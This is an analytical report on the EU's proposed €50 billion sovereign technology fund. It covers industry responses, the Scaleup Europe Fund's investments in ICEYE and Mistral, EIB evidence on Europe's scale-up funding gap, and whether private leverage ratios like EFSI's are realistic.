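### The European Parliament, Washington and Beijing

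The European Parliament can amend the Quantum Act, so it could write conditions for the fund into the law, such as rules on voting rights or on which companies qualify. It can only accept or reject the long-term budget that the governments have agreed. The views of the Parliament's political groups on the fund are not yet clear.

The same is true of the American and Chinese governments. But their existing policies are part of the reason the EU wants such a fund. NewsIreland.EU reports that President Trump has restricted foreign access to advanced models, that China has proposed export controls, and that the EU fears being locked out. The article gives no details of either measure, so it is hard to tell how much of Europe's supply they affect. Still, they make the Commission's warning about foreign governments more credible for AI than its examples from the chip industry could.

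## How investors, industry groups and commentators responded

European industry welcomed the Quantum Act in its first week, but much of the praise was for the law as a whole, and those offering it said little about the fund. Companies and associations gave some of their most detailed views on public investment in technology before November 2026, when commenting on earlier EU programmes or asking for new ones.

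### The first welcomes

Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry welcomed "the proposals" on 25 November, the day they were made, according to B.T.'s *EU planlægger milliardfond til kunstig intelligens og kvanteteknologi* (2026). He said that Europe has the research and the talent but is not good enough at turning them into global technology companies, and that the confederation fully backs the regulation. In the remarks B.T. reported, he did not name the fund, but he warned that without concrete investment Europe would lose companies that have to move across the Atlantic to grow, which is very close to Virkkunen's argument for STEF. Denmark's government is among the seven that want a smaller EU budget, so the country's largest business lobby may be asking for money the government would rather not contribute.

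The quantum industry gave its views at a conference in Dublin on 30 November, where a Commission official called the Quantum Act Europe's "one big shot". Stanciuc (2026), in *Quantum leaders back EU’s Quantum Act but flag gaps at Dublin conference*, described the mood as a mixture of relief and worry. Cécile Perrault of the European Quantum Industry Consortium (QuIC) called the proposal "great" but objected to restrictions on critical components. Lene Oddershede of Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which is funding the construction of a quantum computer, said Europe does not produce several of the materials the industry needs. Oddershede also warned that the EU's borders were becoming "a bit too tight" for the partners and chips it still depends on.

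Both were talking about the Act's supply rules, but their worry also matters for the fund. A quantum start-up with €200 million of new capital would still need foreign parts. If the rules make those parts harder to get, it will spend some of the money finding or developing substitutes.

In March, CEPS called for a quantum sovereign fund, the closest any research institute has come to endorsing the proposal. That does not necessarily mean CEPS would support a fund with a wider remit.

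### Conditions that industry had already set

DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels trade association whose members include large American technology companies, asked for bigger public stakes almost a year before the Commission proposed the fund. In a paper of 15 December 2025, DIGITALEUROPE's *Quantum Act*, the association wanted the European Innovation Council to buy larger shares in promising companies, because its investments of €10 million to €30 million could not compete with American venture capital. It attached several conditions:

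- Officials should decide within three months, as private venture investors do.
- The EU should reserve money for quantum hardware and applications.
- Grants should take priority over loans, which suit hardware companies badly because they take years to develop a product.
- Public bodies should take the first losses on some investments, to bring in private money.

STEF would meet the request for larger stakes, but the Commission has not settled the points about speed, reserved money and first losses. The association's preference for grants is harder for an equity fund to meet. A company still trying to turn a prototype into a product may have to give up a large part of its shares to raise much money, while a grant would take none. The association therefore wanted both grants and equity.

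The *Joint industry statement Innovate in Europe scale in Europe* also discusses speed in its comments on the European Competitiveness Fund, the most likely source of the EU's contribution to STEF. The statement is undated but discusses the rules for the EU's next research programme, which the Commission proposed in July 2025. It welcomes a draft limit of seven months for awarding research grants but asks for even faster decisions. Seven months would be far too slow for an equity investor, since a company raising money usually wants to close the deal before its cash runs out and will not wait for one slow participant.

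On 11 February 2026, ahead of a meeting of EU leaders, 75 chief executives called for simpler rules, public procurement and investment in technology, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *75 European CEOs call for urgent EU tech investment* (2026). Their call predated the fund, and investment was only one of their three requests.

### What private investors stand to gain or lose

Venture and growth investors could become STEF's partners or competitors. On 25 November HedgeCo.Net assessed the fund from their perspective, in its own words rather than a named investor's. It expected a well-designed fund to anchor large financing rounds and attract limited partners (the pension funds and other institutions that invest in private funds). It warned that a badly governed fund could distort prices or crowd out private funds.

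Suppose a private fund offers €150 million for 15% of a company, valuing it at €1 billion. STEF's managers also want to keep the company in Europe, so they offer the same sum for only 10%, valuing it at €1.5 billion. The founders accept STEF's offer. If they later sell the company for €1.2 billion, STEF gets back €120 million and loses €30 million. The private fund would have made €30 million on the terms it proposed. After a few such cases, private managers must either overpay or stop bidding, and the pension funds that invest through them have less reason to back European technology.

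The usual safeguard is for the public fund to buy the same kind of shares as a private investor, at the price that investor negotiates. This also helps governments legally, because EU state aid rules generally do not treat an investment as a subsidy if private investors put in a significant amount on the same terms.

Equal terms would stop STEF from outbidding a private fund in a particular deal, but prices could still rise overall if STEF tried to invest €50 billion in a small number of large European companies. Whether that would be harmful depends on why prices are lower now. If European founders sell shares cheaply because few local investors can afford a large stake, higher prices are part of the fund's purpose. But STEF would be overpaying if prices are lower because the companies have worse prospects.

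Existing funds have a particular interest in STEF. EQT, which manages the Scaleup Europe Fund, could benefit if a larger European investor joined later rounds or bought its stakes when it needed to sell. It could also compete with STEF for the same companies, since the two funds would cover many of the same technologies.

### The Tech Creators and the Paris call

The large companies that met in Paris on 2 December had been campaigning together since the spring. *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Star on 6 May, described an article that seven chief executives had published in several European newspapers after meeting von der Leyen. The executives complained that Europe was "still debating regulation" while others had moved on to using AI in machines and robots. They wanted a stronger industrial policy and merger rules that would let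 European companies grow.

The signatories ran seven of the eight companies that later met in Paris, all except BMW. Fouquet, Faury and colleagues wrote in *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet co-signed opinion piece with European technology companies* that the priority was to grow "entire strategic ecosystems", from research and start-ups to global champions. In the text on Ericsson's website, they asked for digital rules that work as "agile guardrails" and let companies agree their own data-sharing contracts. A stronger industrial policy could well include public investment, but simpler rules and easier mergers would cost taxpayers nothing directly.

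According to The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*, by June the seven had formed the European Tech Creators, a standing lobby group with direct access to von der Leyen. On 3 December, Yehaiten (2026) reported in *Intelligence artificielle* that the seven and BMW had agreed at that month's summit to work together on European technology and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Mistral and ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker, plan European computing capacity for advanced AI models. BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML want to develop large chip-design centres, and Airbus and Mistral intend to use AI to help design, certify and build low-emission aircraft.

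The French presidency estimates that these projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) said they could "generate" up to €150 billion a year, which sounds like revenue. The figure is a projection of wider economic effects, and a politically convenient one, so it should carry little weight in arguments about how much Europe should invest. Some 80 European companies also presented about 30 further projects in Paris worth more than €3 billion, which is a firmer figure. These projects average roughly €100 million each, a size the Scaleup Europe Fund could already handle, although a few could be much larger.

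The Paris call, which the Élysée published on the evening of the summit, sets out "conditions for success" and ends with a "joint call for action". Yehaiten's report does not connect the eight companies with the call, so it is not evidence that they signed it. It is also unclear whether the call mentions STEF. In Paris, according to González, large companies wanted faster bureaucracy and more resources for technology infrastructure. The request for resources fits the infrastructure investor that the Commission had in mind in June, but it could equally mean grants, loans or public contracts.

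Big companies can also do some of what the Commission wants from the fund. ASML put €1.3 billion into Mistral in September 2025, more than four times the largest investment the Scaleup Europe Fund can make. Making mergers easier would let such companies buy younger ones outright, which would give founders a European buyer when they want to sell. It might also reduce competition and raise prices for customers, which is why the EU reviews large mergers.

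### Can officials choose the right companies?

Economists have long objected that governments choose companies badly, and the objection applies equally to STEF. Officials lose little by choosing badly because the money isn't their own. They may find it hard to drop a failing company that employs people in an important minister's region. Venture investors expect most investments to disappoint and a few to pay for the rest, but a public investor has to explain every failure to a parliament. Politically connected companies also have a better chance of persuading officials that they are "strategic".

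The Next Web reported criticism of how close the Tech Creators had come to policymaking. A start-up with ten employees has no comparable way to reach the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Yehaiten reported that in Paris she insisted on concentrating investment where technological dependence is greatest. That is one possible test for choosing investments, but it would only narrow the choice to certain industries and would not help officials choose among the companies in them.

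Past failures don't settle whether officials choose companies worse than private investors do. Gupta recalls that Germany promised Intel almost €9.9 billion for a chip factory in Magdeburg, which the company abandoned in 2025. German public bodies also backed a €600 million convertible loan to Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that went bankrupt in March 2025. But Volkswagen and Goldman Sachs, two of Northvolt's largest shareholders, lost money too. A fair comparison would cover both groups' whole portfolios and the good companies each turned down.

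The Commission's answer is the equal-terms condition it set in June, before it proposed the fund, which would require a company to first persuade a private investor to risk their own money. This is a reasonable protection against funding political favourites. It works least well for companies that matter to Europe's security but do not look profitable, because they may not find a private investor willing to go first.

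DIGITALEUROPE's December 2025 paper points to another way of limiting mistakes. France's PROQCIMA programme offers up to €500 million in grants to five quantum hardware companies over ten years. It reviews them every two years and continues with the best performers, so officials do not need to know at the start which design will win. STEF could copy this by investing in stages, but its managers would need to be willing to stop funding weaker companies.

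Gupta, writing on 29 November, doubts the fund for nearly the opposite reason. Gupta thinks the EU does well when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, as with its supercomputers, and badly when a plan relies on private money it cannot command. Gupta therefore expects STEF to be "smaller and later than announced". This is a forecast about fundraising, not an argument against public ownership. The supercomputers are also weak evidence of how well officials would choose companies, since buying a machine to a written specification is easier than judging a young company whose technology may never work.

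### Market reform as an alternative

Critics of public funds often argue that Europe should fix its capital markets first. In May 2026, six months before the proposal, the think tank Centre for European Reform (CER, 2026) wrote that Europe lacks a deep pool of private finance for technology companies, and that the EU's planned capital markets union is meant to address this. It did not compare that reform with a fund like STEF.

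The argument for putting reform first has three parts. A single capital market would make it easier for an investor in Munich to back a company in Lisbon without mastering another country's insolvency, tax and securities rules. Pension reform would increase the money available to invest. Dutch workers' contributions build up in large funds that can put some of the money into young companies, while in Germany, France and Italy most contributions go straight to today's pensioners. Simpler company law would let a start-up operate across the EU under one set of rules. If these changes worked, private investors could supply far more than €50 billion every year without anyone in Brussels having to choose the companies.

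CER also lists European successes, including ASML, SAP, Spotify and Booking.com, which grew large without a fund of this kind. But two of them illustrate the Commission's worry, because Booking.com has belonged to an American group since 2005 and Spotify listed its shares in New York.

The Commission agrees that reform is needed. It published a strategy for a "savings and investments union" in March 2025 and has been preparing an optional EU-wide regime for companies. De Luca and Évroux, in a European Parliament briefing of 20 November 2026, also considered more private investment key to Europe's quantum ambitions. The Commission argues for a fund as well because it sees the need as urgent. Virkkunen said on 25 November that Europe had to speed up now, and in Dublin on 30 November that the coming years would decide whether it "becomes a true quantum industrial power".

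The slow pace of reform supports her argument. The EU launched the capital markets union in 2015 and has still not completed it, and pension systems are mostly a matter for national governments, which the Commission cannot overrule. But STEF would also be slow, since EU money is unlikely before 2028. The fund and the reforms are also more interdependent than they appear in the debate, because the fund needs private co-investors and larger European pension funds would be the most natural ones. The conflict between them is political, because a government that has just paid into a €50 billion fund may feel it has done enough for technology companies and leave the harder reforms to its successor.

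## Whether firms leave Europe for lack of growth capital

Supporters of the fund and supporters of market reform agree that Europe's growing technology companies are short of money. Virkkunen's argument also depends on her claim that this shortage drives companies abroad. There is good evidence that European companies raise less than American ones, but much weaker evidence that this is why some of them leave.

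### How a growth round works

A growth round usually depends on one investor, the lead, who negotiates the price of the new shares, examines the company's accounts and technology, and makes one of the largest investments. Others then join at the same price, often because they trust the lead's judgement. Without a lead, a company may fail to raise anything, even if many smaller investors are interested.

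How much a lead investor can put into a company depends on the size of its fund. Fund managers limit their investment in any one company so that a single failure cannot ruin the fund. If the limit is 10%, a €400 million investment needs a €4 billion fund. Ten €400 million funds hold the same total, but each can invest only €40 million in a company, so all ten would have to back the same company to match that investment. Managers also tend to reserve money for a company's later rounds. If the €4 billion fund reserves half of its €400 million limit, its first investment is only €200 million.

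Few European growth funds seem to be that large, although reliable counts are hard to find. *EQT Wins the Race* (2026), a forum post and so a weak source, calls the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund the largest of its kind ever mobilised in Europe. If so, any other growth fund above €4 billion is smaller than €5 billion. Europe has much bigger buyout funds, but they mostly buy control of mature companies. Specialist quantum funds are much smaller. IT-Online, a technology news site, reported that the Paris investor Quantonation had launched a €220 million fund, and that a €300 million fund from Denmark's 55North was a record. With a 10% limit, they could invest at most €22 million and €30 million respectively in one company.

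### What the EIB found

The most detailed evidence comes from the EIB, which has some stake in the answer because it runs funds for scale-ups and may help set up STEF. *The scale-up gap* (Fratto, Gatti and colleagues, 2024) used PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals, to find companies that had completed at least one deal between 2013 and 2023 at a valuation of $500 million to $10 billion. It identified 261 companies in the EU, 248 in San Francisco and 70 in London, and traced the money each had raised since it was founded.

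Up to their fifth year, companies in all three places had raised similar amounts on average. Those in San Francisco then pulled ahead, and by the tenth year the EU companies had raised 50% less. The comparison includes only companies that were at least ten years old, so younger ones could not distort the later years. The gap remained after the economists controlled for industry, founding year and the state of the economy.

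San Francisco is a demanding benchmark, and companies in most other American cities might trail it too. The sample also leaves out companies that never reached $500 million, including any that stayed small because nobody would fund them. If Europe has more of these unfunded companies, the true gap is wider than 50%.

The gap ranges from 29% in Germany to 60% in the Benelux countries. Mack (2024), in a policy brief for the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin, gives it as 71% in Germany and 40% in Benelux. Mack's figures are probably the amounts that companies raised as a share of San Francisco's, since the two figures for each place add up to 100%.

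Most European companies that fall behind seem to do so well before they need investments as large as STEF's, which would start at €300 million. In 2021–2023, according to Fratto and colleagues, the EU had nearly 7,000 start-ups valued below $50 million, just over half as many as the United States. Between $50 million and $500 million it had only 15% as many, and between $500 million and $10 billion it had 178 against 1,496, or 12%. Most of the drop therefore comes while companies are raising tens of millions. Lower European valuations explain part of this pattern, because they can put a European company in a lower bracket than an identical American one. According to Elcano Royal Institute's *Scaling needs scale*, European companies are nearly as likely as American ones to raise some initial investment, but only half as likely to reach a round of $15 million or more.

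### Foreign investors, moves and sales

Fratto and colleagues also recorded who financed these companies and what became of them:

| | EU | London | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign lead or sole investor in the deal that took the company to $500 million | 82% | 80% | 14% |
| Listed on a stock exchange | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Merged or sold | 26% | 37% | 26% |
| Foreign buyer, among those merged or sold | over 60% | – | 13% |

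London companies raise more than EU ones, even though London's figure is almost the same as the 82% that is often the most quoted sign of Europe's weakness. Relying on foreign lead investors therefore does not in itself keep a company short of money. The EIB economists also compared EU companies whose main backer at the $500 million mark was European with those whose main backer was foreign, and found that both groups had raised money at a similar speed. If a lack of European investors were holding companies back, those with foreign backers should have raised money faster. Foreign investors may already fill the gap for any company good enough to attract them, or something other than the supply of investors may limit how much European companies can raise.

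The study also counts relocations, which the Commission's papers do not. Of scale-ups founded in the EU, 15% had relocated, compared with 12% of those founded in London and 9% of those founded in the United States. About three quarters of the EU companies' moves were to places outside the EU, most notably the United States, so 11 or 12 in every 100 EU scale-ups made such a move. But in about half of all relocations, the company opened a second headquarters in another country, so the number that left the EU entirely is probably nearer six in 100. Fratto and colleagues also cite an estimate by Weik and Braun (2021) that roughly one in ten early American venture investments leads the European start-up to relocate.

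EU scale-ups are more often sold to foreign buyers than moved abroad. If 26% merged or were sold, and over 60% of those had a foreign buyer, about 16% of all scale-ups came under foreign ownership, mostly American. Companies with a foreign lead investor were more likely to be sold to a foreign buyer. The investor may have introduced the buyer, or the same companies may appeal to both. European buyers are scarce in any case. The EU companies that spend the most on research and development devoted only 2% of their acquisition spending between 2013 and 2023 to companies in the EU.

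Some companies stay in Europe but sell their shares elsewhere. Of the EU scale-ups that listed, 38% chose a foreign stock exchange, usually an American one. IT-Online reported that IQM, a Finnish maker of quantum computers, became a unicorn (a private company worth over $1 billion) and about six months later announced plans to list in the United States. A company can list abroad without moving its engineers, but it gains more foreign shareholders.

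### Two different figures of 5%

Officials and journalists often support the case for the fund with a figure of 5%, but they use it for two different things.

Stanciuc cites a Financial Times report that Europe attracts around 5% of global venture capital flows. The Commission's June paper also gives a figure of 5%, but for Europe's share of the money that venture capital funds raise. The Financial Times may have taken its figure from that paper. When a Californian fund invests in a company in Paris, the money counts as raised in America but received in Europe, so the Commission's figure understates what European companies receive.

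The other 5% figure, from Virkkunen's case for quantum start-ups, is European quantum companies' share of global private funding for quantum. It dates back at least to the Commission's quantum strategy of July 2025, which aimed to raise that share, as the electronics site Design & Reuse reported. DigitalEurope (2025) used it in December alongside a figure of over 50% for the United States. Some later reports misstate it. IT-Online, for example, says 5% of "private capital" goes to European quantum computing companies, without limiting the total to quantum funding.

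According to the European Commission's *Quantum Europe Strategy* (2025), about a third of the world's quantum companies are in the EU. If they share 5% of quantum funding, the average EU quantum company receives about a tenth as much as the average company elsewhere. However, a few very large American deals could account for much of that difference. The Commission itself attributes America's progress in quantum to massive investment by its high-tech companies, and an equity fund cannot create European equivalents of Google or IBM.

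### The ladder of EU schemes

The EU already invests in companies through the European Innovation Council, which makes investments of up to €30 million, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which makes investments of €30 million to €300 million. The EIB Group's fund of funds does not invest in companies directly. STEF would make investments above €300 million, where officials see a gap.

That gap may be smaller than it sounds. Paying more than €300 million for a fifth of a company values it at more than €1.5 billion, and paying that much for a tenth values it at more than €3 billion. Many of the EU's 178 scale-ups in 2021–2023 would have been worth less. The €300 million limit is also flexible. *Scaleup Europe Fund*, a page by the fund's manager, EQT, gives the range as €30 million to €300 million, "and far more over time in the companies that break out". Stanciuc reports that the Commission also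 hopes to enlarge the fund from €5 billion to €25 billion. If its largest investment stayed at 6% of its target size, that limit would rise to €1.5 billion, enough to cover much of the gap without a new fund. Officials could still argue that STEF would hold its shares for longer, but the argument about investment size would be weaker.

### The Scaleup Europe Fund so far

Von der Leyen announced the Scaleup Europe Fund in her State of the Union speech in September 2025. The next month the Commission gathered a group of prospective founding investors, whom The Quantum Insider lists alongside the Commission and the EIB Group:

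- Denmark: Novo Holdings, and EIFO, the state's export and investment fund
- Spain: CriteriaCaixa, and Santander with its venture firm Mouro Capital
- Italy: the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and two foundations, Compagnia di San Paolo and Cariplo
- The Netherlands: APG, investing for the pension fund ABP
- Sweden: Wallenberg Investments
- Poland: BGK, the state development bank

The Commission called them private investors, though EIFO and BGK belong to governments.

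From December 2025 to February 2026, the European Innovation Council's investment arm ran a public call for a firm to manage the €5 billion scale-up fund, and it chose EQT in May. The criteria included experience investing in scale-ups and the ability to raise money, according to The Brussels Times' *EU selects EQT to manage €5b scaleup fund for deep tech growth*. The Commission is an investor in the fund, but EQT, a Swedish firm with €291 billion under management, chooses the companies and says it does so independently and on commercial grounds alone.

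The Commission had wanted the first investments by spring 2026. The fund completed its legal steps only on 4 August, according to Paperjam's *The European scale up fund selects Iceye as its first investment*. The next day, EQT announced a deal with ICEYE, a Finnish operator of radar satellites, which can observe the ground at night and through cloud.

The best date for this deal is 5 August 2026, when EQT (2026) announced that the EU fund had co-led ICEYE's funding round. Day (2026), writing for the ICEYE shareholder Seraphim, gave the same account a day later in *ICEYE Series F Backed By EU Scaleup Fund*. ICEYE had announced the round in June, but its release, reproduced in Russia Herald's *ICEYE Leads a New Era of Sovereign Intelligence from Space*, names the American investor General Atlantic as the lead and does not mention the EU fund. EQT's announcement adds that the deal still needed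 regulatory approvals, so the money may have changed hands later, which could explain why Stanciuc dates the fund's first investments to the autumn.

The €450 million cited in most reports is the new money ICEYE raised from all investors in the round, not the fund's investment alone. Existing shareholders also sold some of their shares, which brought the total above €1 billion, according to Evertiq's *ICEYE raises over €1 billion, valuation surpasses €10 billion* (2026). More than half of the total therefore went to those shareholders rather than to the company's growth. EQT has not disclosed how much the fund invested. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Europe's $6B Tech Fund Just Made Its First Big Investment*, puts it at €300 million but cites no source, and the figure may be the fund's upper limit for a single investment. If all €300 million had gone into new shares, General Atlantic and the eight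 other investors that ICEYE named in June would have supplied only €150 million between them, which is possible but unlikely for a round that General Atlantic led.

ICEYE does not look like a company that was short of capital. In 2025 it had revenue of over €250 million and earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of over €100 million. Its valuation rose from €2.4 billion to more than €10 billion in half a year, according to *EQT:s nya jättefond gör debut, satsar på finskt spionsatellitbolag* (Staunstrup, 2026). Other investors in the round included Nokia, Finnish pension insurers and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. The EU fund may have committed early and not announced it until the fund legally existed, so it could have helped attract the others. But it is hard to argue that ICEYE would have left Finland without the fund's investment.

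The Scaleup Europe Fund's investment in Mistral AI makes a better case for larger individual investments. On 8 September Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of over €21 billion, which the company called the largest round ever for a privately owned European technology company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, names Samsung as the leader and the Scaleup Europe Fund as a co-leader. Colliander (2026), in *Miljardregn över europeiska AI-jätten när svenska EQT kliver in*, citing Bloomberg, adds a third leader, the American firm PSG Equity, an existing shareholder. At its usual maximum of €300 million, the Scaleup Europe Fund would have supplied a tenth of the money. Europe's best-known AI company thus needed Korean and American investors to help lead its biggest round, but it raised the money and is still based in Paris.

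The fund has reportedly also backed The Exploration Company, a Franco-German developer of cargo spacecraft, but the date and terms of the deal are unclear.

### Other explanations for the gap

European companies may raise less money because investors have less capital to invest, or because investors expect lower returns from them. The Commission emphasizes the supply of capital. Most rival explanations concern the companies' prospects, which STEF would do little to improve.

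Europe's divided market is one possible reason its companies raise less capital than American ones. A company that has succeeded in France still has to deal with different laws, languages and buyers in Germany and Poland. It grows more slowly than an American rival, so it can use less capital and offers investors a smaller return. This would fit the EIB's finding that the gap opens after the fifth year, when many companies are expanding beyond their home country. But a shortage of large funds would produce the same pattern, because funding rounds also get big at that stage.

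Weak stock exchanges could affect even companies that are years from listing, because investors pay less for shares if they expect a poor price when they sell. Fratto and colleagues found that EU companies that listed abroad had larger increases in valuation than those that listed at home, even though they raised less money. But EU scale-ups list at least as often as San Francisco's, so weak exchanges are not keeping them from listing, and any harm comes through lower share prices.

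Cautious pension funds are one reason for the shortage of growth capital that the Commission describes, rather than a competing explanation for why firms leave. European households keep much of their savings in cash and other low-risk forms, and little of the money reaches young companies. Mack found that venture investment tends to be higher in EU countries where households put more of their savings into capital markets. However, the EIB's country figures don't fit this pattern well. The Netherlands has the large pension funds that reformers want and Germany mostly lacks, but the gap for Benelux companies is twice as wide as for German ones. The figures cover few companies, so this is only weak evidence. Dutch pension funds may invest most of their money outside Europe, in which case bigger pension funds elsewhere would help less than reformers hope.

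In quantum technology, the lack of large customers may matter most. The European Commission wrote in its quantum strategy that big European industrial companies have been slow to adopt the technology, which leaves start-ups without sufficient market prospects. Although one company proves little, ICEYE seems to have attracted capital because it had customers. Seven European governments have bought its satellite systems, it has contracts worth over €1.5 billion still to fulfil, and investors from three continents wanted its shares.

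### Evidence that would tell them apart

If promising European companies go without money, the investors who do fund them should be able to buy in cheaply and earn unusually high returns. The EIB study measures this roughly by dividing a company's value when it lists by everything it has raised. The ratio was higher in San Francisco than in the EU, which is evidence against a simple shortage of capital. But Fratto and colleagues point out that a high ratio could come from a livelier stock market as well as from better companies. Comparing what late-stage funds in Europe and America earned over the same years, after fees, would be more convincing.

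Researchers could also match European companies with American ones that have similar products, revenue and growth. If the European companies still raised less, or gave up a larger stake for the same sum, the problem would lie with investors. If there were no difference, the problem would lie with markets and customers.

A company's finances at the time it moved help show whether it left Europe for lack of growth capital. Departures soon after a company failed to raise a round in Europe would support Virkkunen's claim. If companies with plenty of cash leave just as often, or leave after winning a large American customer, a bigger fund would not have kept them. The EIB's figures record that companies moved, but not their reasons for moving.

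The Scaleup Europe Fund could provide some of this evidence. In a few years, researchers could compare the companies it backed with those it nearly backed, and see whether the second group raised less money or moved abroad more often. EQT would have to tell them which companies it turned down. The results would probably come after Parliament and the governments have decided whether to authorise STEF.

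## Whether the fund can reach €50 billion

If Parliament and the governments authorise STEF, most of its money would still have to come from investors the EU cannot command. The Commission hopes that each euro from the EU budget will attract up to six more. At six to one, a €50 billion fund needs €50 billion ÷ 7 from the EU, or about €7.1 billion, and the other €42.9 billion from elsewhere. The number of euros of other money raised for each euro of public money is the leverage ratio, and the size of the fund changes quickly with it:

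| Other euros per EU euro | Size of the fund if the EU pays in €7.1 billion | EU money needed to reach €50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | €50.0 billion | €7.1 billion |
| 3 | €28.6 billion | €12.5 billion |
| 2 | €21.4 billion | €16.7 billion |
| 1 | €14.3 billion | €25.0 billion |

Since the ratio is given as "up to" six, six is the best case. With a lower ratio, the EU could still reach €50 billion by paying more, but €16.7 billion, a third of the fund, would be a lot to ask of governments that are already arguing over cuts to the next budget.

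### Who would supply the six euros

Accounts of the ratio differ on whose money counts. InternetUA's *ЄС планує створити фонд на €50 млрд для інвестицій у ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the Financial Times, describes up to six euros of private money for each euro from the EU. Gupta describes six private euros for every public one, and counts money from national governments and the EIB as public. An official could also have meant six euros from anyone other than the EU, in which case money from governments and the EIB would count toward the six.

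The difference is worth billions to private investors. Suppose that governments and the EIB are willing to put in €15 billion between them:

| Meaning of "six to one" | EU budget | Governments and EIB | Private investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six private euros per EU euro | €5.0 billion | €15.0 billion | €30.0 billion |
| Six private euros per public euro | part of €7.1 billion | the rest of the €7.1 billion | €42.9 billion |
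| Six euros from any other source per EU euro | €7.1 billion | €15.0 billion | €27.9 billion |

Gupta's version cannot include the €15 billion, because its public money totals €7.1 billion. InternetUA's wording fits the top row, but it came through another Ukrainian outlet, so a nuance in the original could have been lost. In all of these versions, private investors supply more than half of the fund.

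The EIB may not supply any of the €15 billion in the example above. According to InternetUA, Virkkunen has discussed the idea with the bank, which could offer financial expertise without taking on investment risk. Kitson and Gupta, however, report that the EIB would be one of the fund's sources of money. If InternetUA is right, national treasuries would have to find the whole €15 billion. The split may be clearer by February, when the Commission reportedly plans to present the details to EU leaders at Alden Biesen. The Commission also wants an independent manager, as the Scaleup Europe Fund has, to keep politics out of investment decisions.

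A more important ambiguity is whether the six euros would go into the fund itself or into the same companies alongside it. If the Scaleup Europe Fund put its usual maximum of €300 million into Mistral's €3 billion round in September, for example, other investors supplied nine euros for each of its own. If money invested alongside STEF counts, six to one is easy to reach, since a small investor in a popular round can report a high ratio without having persuaded anyone else to invest. But STEF itself would then hold only about €7 billion, not much more than the Scaleup Europe Fund's €5 billion, and would struggle to make the larger investments that officials give as the reason for having it.

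### The nearest test

A similar appeal, the European Tech Champions Initiative (ETCI), raised €3.75 billion in its first round in 2023. The EIB Group runs this fund of funds and financed it together with national governments. Stanciuc reports that the EIB Group counts 15 unicorns in the portfolios of the funds it backed. This suggests that the managers found valuable companies, though some of those companies would surely have found investors anyway.

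The second round is a better guide to private investors' willingness to invest. On 9 November 2026, sixteen days before the Commission proposed STEF, the EIB Group announced that investors and governments would put more than €10 billion into European scale-ups. The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026) reports that seven governments (Bulgaria, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain) are committing about €2 billion to the fund of funds. The remaining €8 billion or more would come from 14 large investors, including APG, BBVA, ABN AMRO and Banco Santander, which say they intend to invest it in the European "innovation and scale-up ecosystem".

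Investors in a private fund normally start by expressing interest, without committing any money. At a closing, they sign a contract to supply up to a fixed amount. The manager then calls for the money as deals come up, often over about five years, and companies receive it only then. The seven governments are at the closing stage, but the fourteen investors have only expressed interest, and the wording would let them keep their word by investing in a different European fund.

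Paperjam's *Tech Champions* puts the second ETCI round at just over €2.17 billion, including €50 million from Luxembourg. This is close to what the governments are committing and far below €10 billion, so the fund does not appear to include the private €8 billion. The total is also less than 60% of what the 2023 round raised, though more could follow because this was only the first closing. France is not on the list of seven, even though Macron backs a €50 billion figure for STEF.

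Dividing €8 billion by €2 billion gives a ratio of four to one. If every declared intention became a contract and STEF achieved the same ratio, €7.1 billion of EU money would produce a fund of about €36 billion. If half the intentions fell through, the ratio would be two to one and the fund would reach €21.4 billion. Both estimates are generous because they credit ETCI with private money that may never pass through it.

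The €42.9 billion STEF would need is also over five times what the fourteen investors say they intend to invest, and STEF would be seeking money from some of the same investors. APG and Santander were among the prospective founders of the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Commission hopes to enlarge by €20 billion. The EIB has its own programme, TechEU, which Stanciuc says aims to mobilise €70 billion for European technology by 2027. If a pension fund has set aside €500 million for European growth companies, any money it puts into one of these is no longer available for the others.

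Raising the €42.9 billion from investors in stages makes the total less daunting. Over five years, it comes to about €8.6 billion a year, and STEF could begin buying stakes after a first closing at a fraction of its target.

### What became of earlier ratios

Six to one is modest by the standards of earlier EU programmes. The European Fund for Strategic Investments (EFSI), also known as the Juncker Plan after the Commission president who launched it in 2015, aimed for fifteen euros of total investment for each euro of its own. It had €33.5 billion, made up of a €26 billion guarantee from the EU budget and €7.5 billion of the EIB's own money. The EIB Group would use this to support about €100 billion of its own loans and investments, which would help finance projects worth five times as much in total.

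By the end of 2022, the EIB Group reported that EFSI had mobilised €503 billion, just above its €500 billion target. The EU's spending watchdog disagreed. In *The European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2025), the European Court of Auditors estimated that the figure was €131 billion too high. Two items account for most of the correction:

- €77.4 billion came from money that had not reached any company. Banks and investment funds were still holding €7.8 billion of EFSI financing, nearly all of it for equity, and the EIB Group had already counted the investment it expected that money to bring.
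- €46.1 billion was investment that other EU programmes had helped to bring about, and which EFSI should not have counted as its own.

Cancelled projects and mismatched reporting dates explain the rest.

The corrected figure of €372 billion is still about eleven times EFSI's €33.5 billion. In purely numerical terms, that exceeds the ratio the EU now wants for STEF. The auditors also concluded that EFSI had contributed substantially to closing Europe's investment gap.

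But EFSI's target was easier to reach. A guarantee costs money only when an investment fails, and by the end of 2023 the EU had paid out €309 million on its €26 billion guarantee. STEF would have to pay for its shares in cash. The EIB can also borrow cheaply and lend the proceeds, which is how €33.5 billion was to become €100 billion. Equity investments get almost no such boost from borrowing. In EFSI's main equity portfolio for infrastructure and innovation, one euro supported one euro of EIB Group investment, and the reported multiple of 14 came entirely from counting other investors' money in the same funds and projects. STEF could claim a similar multiple for the companies it invests in, but that money would not count towards the fund's own €50 billion.

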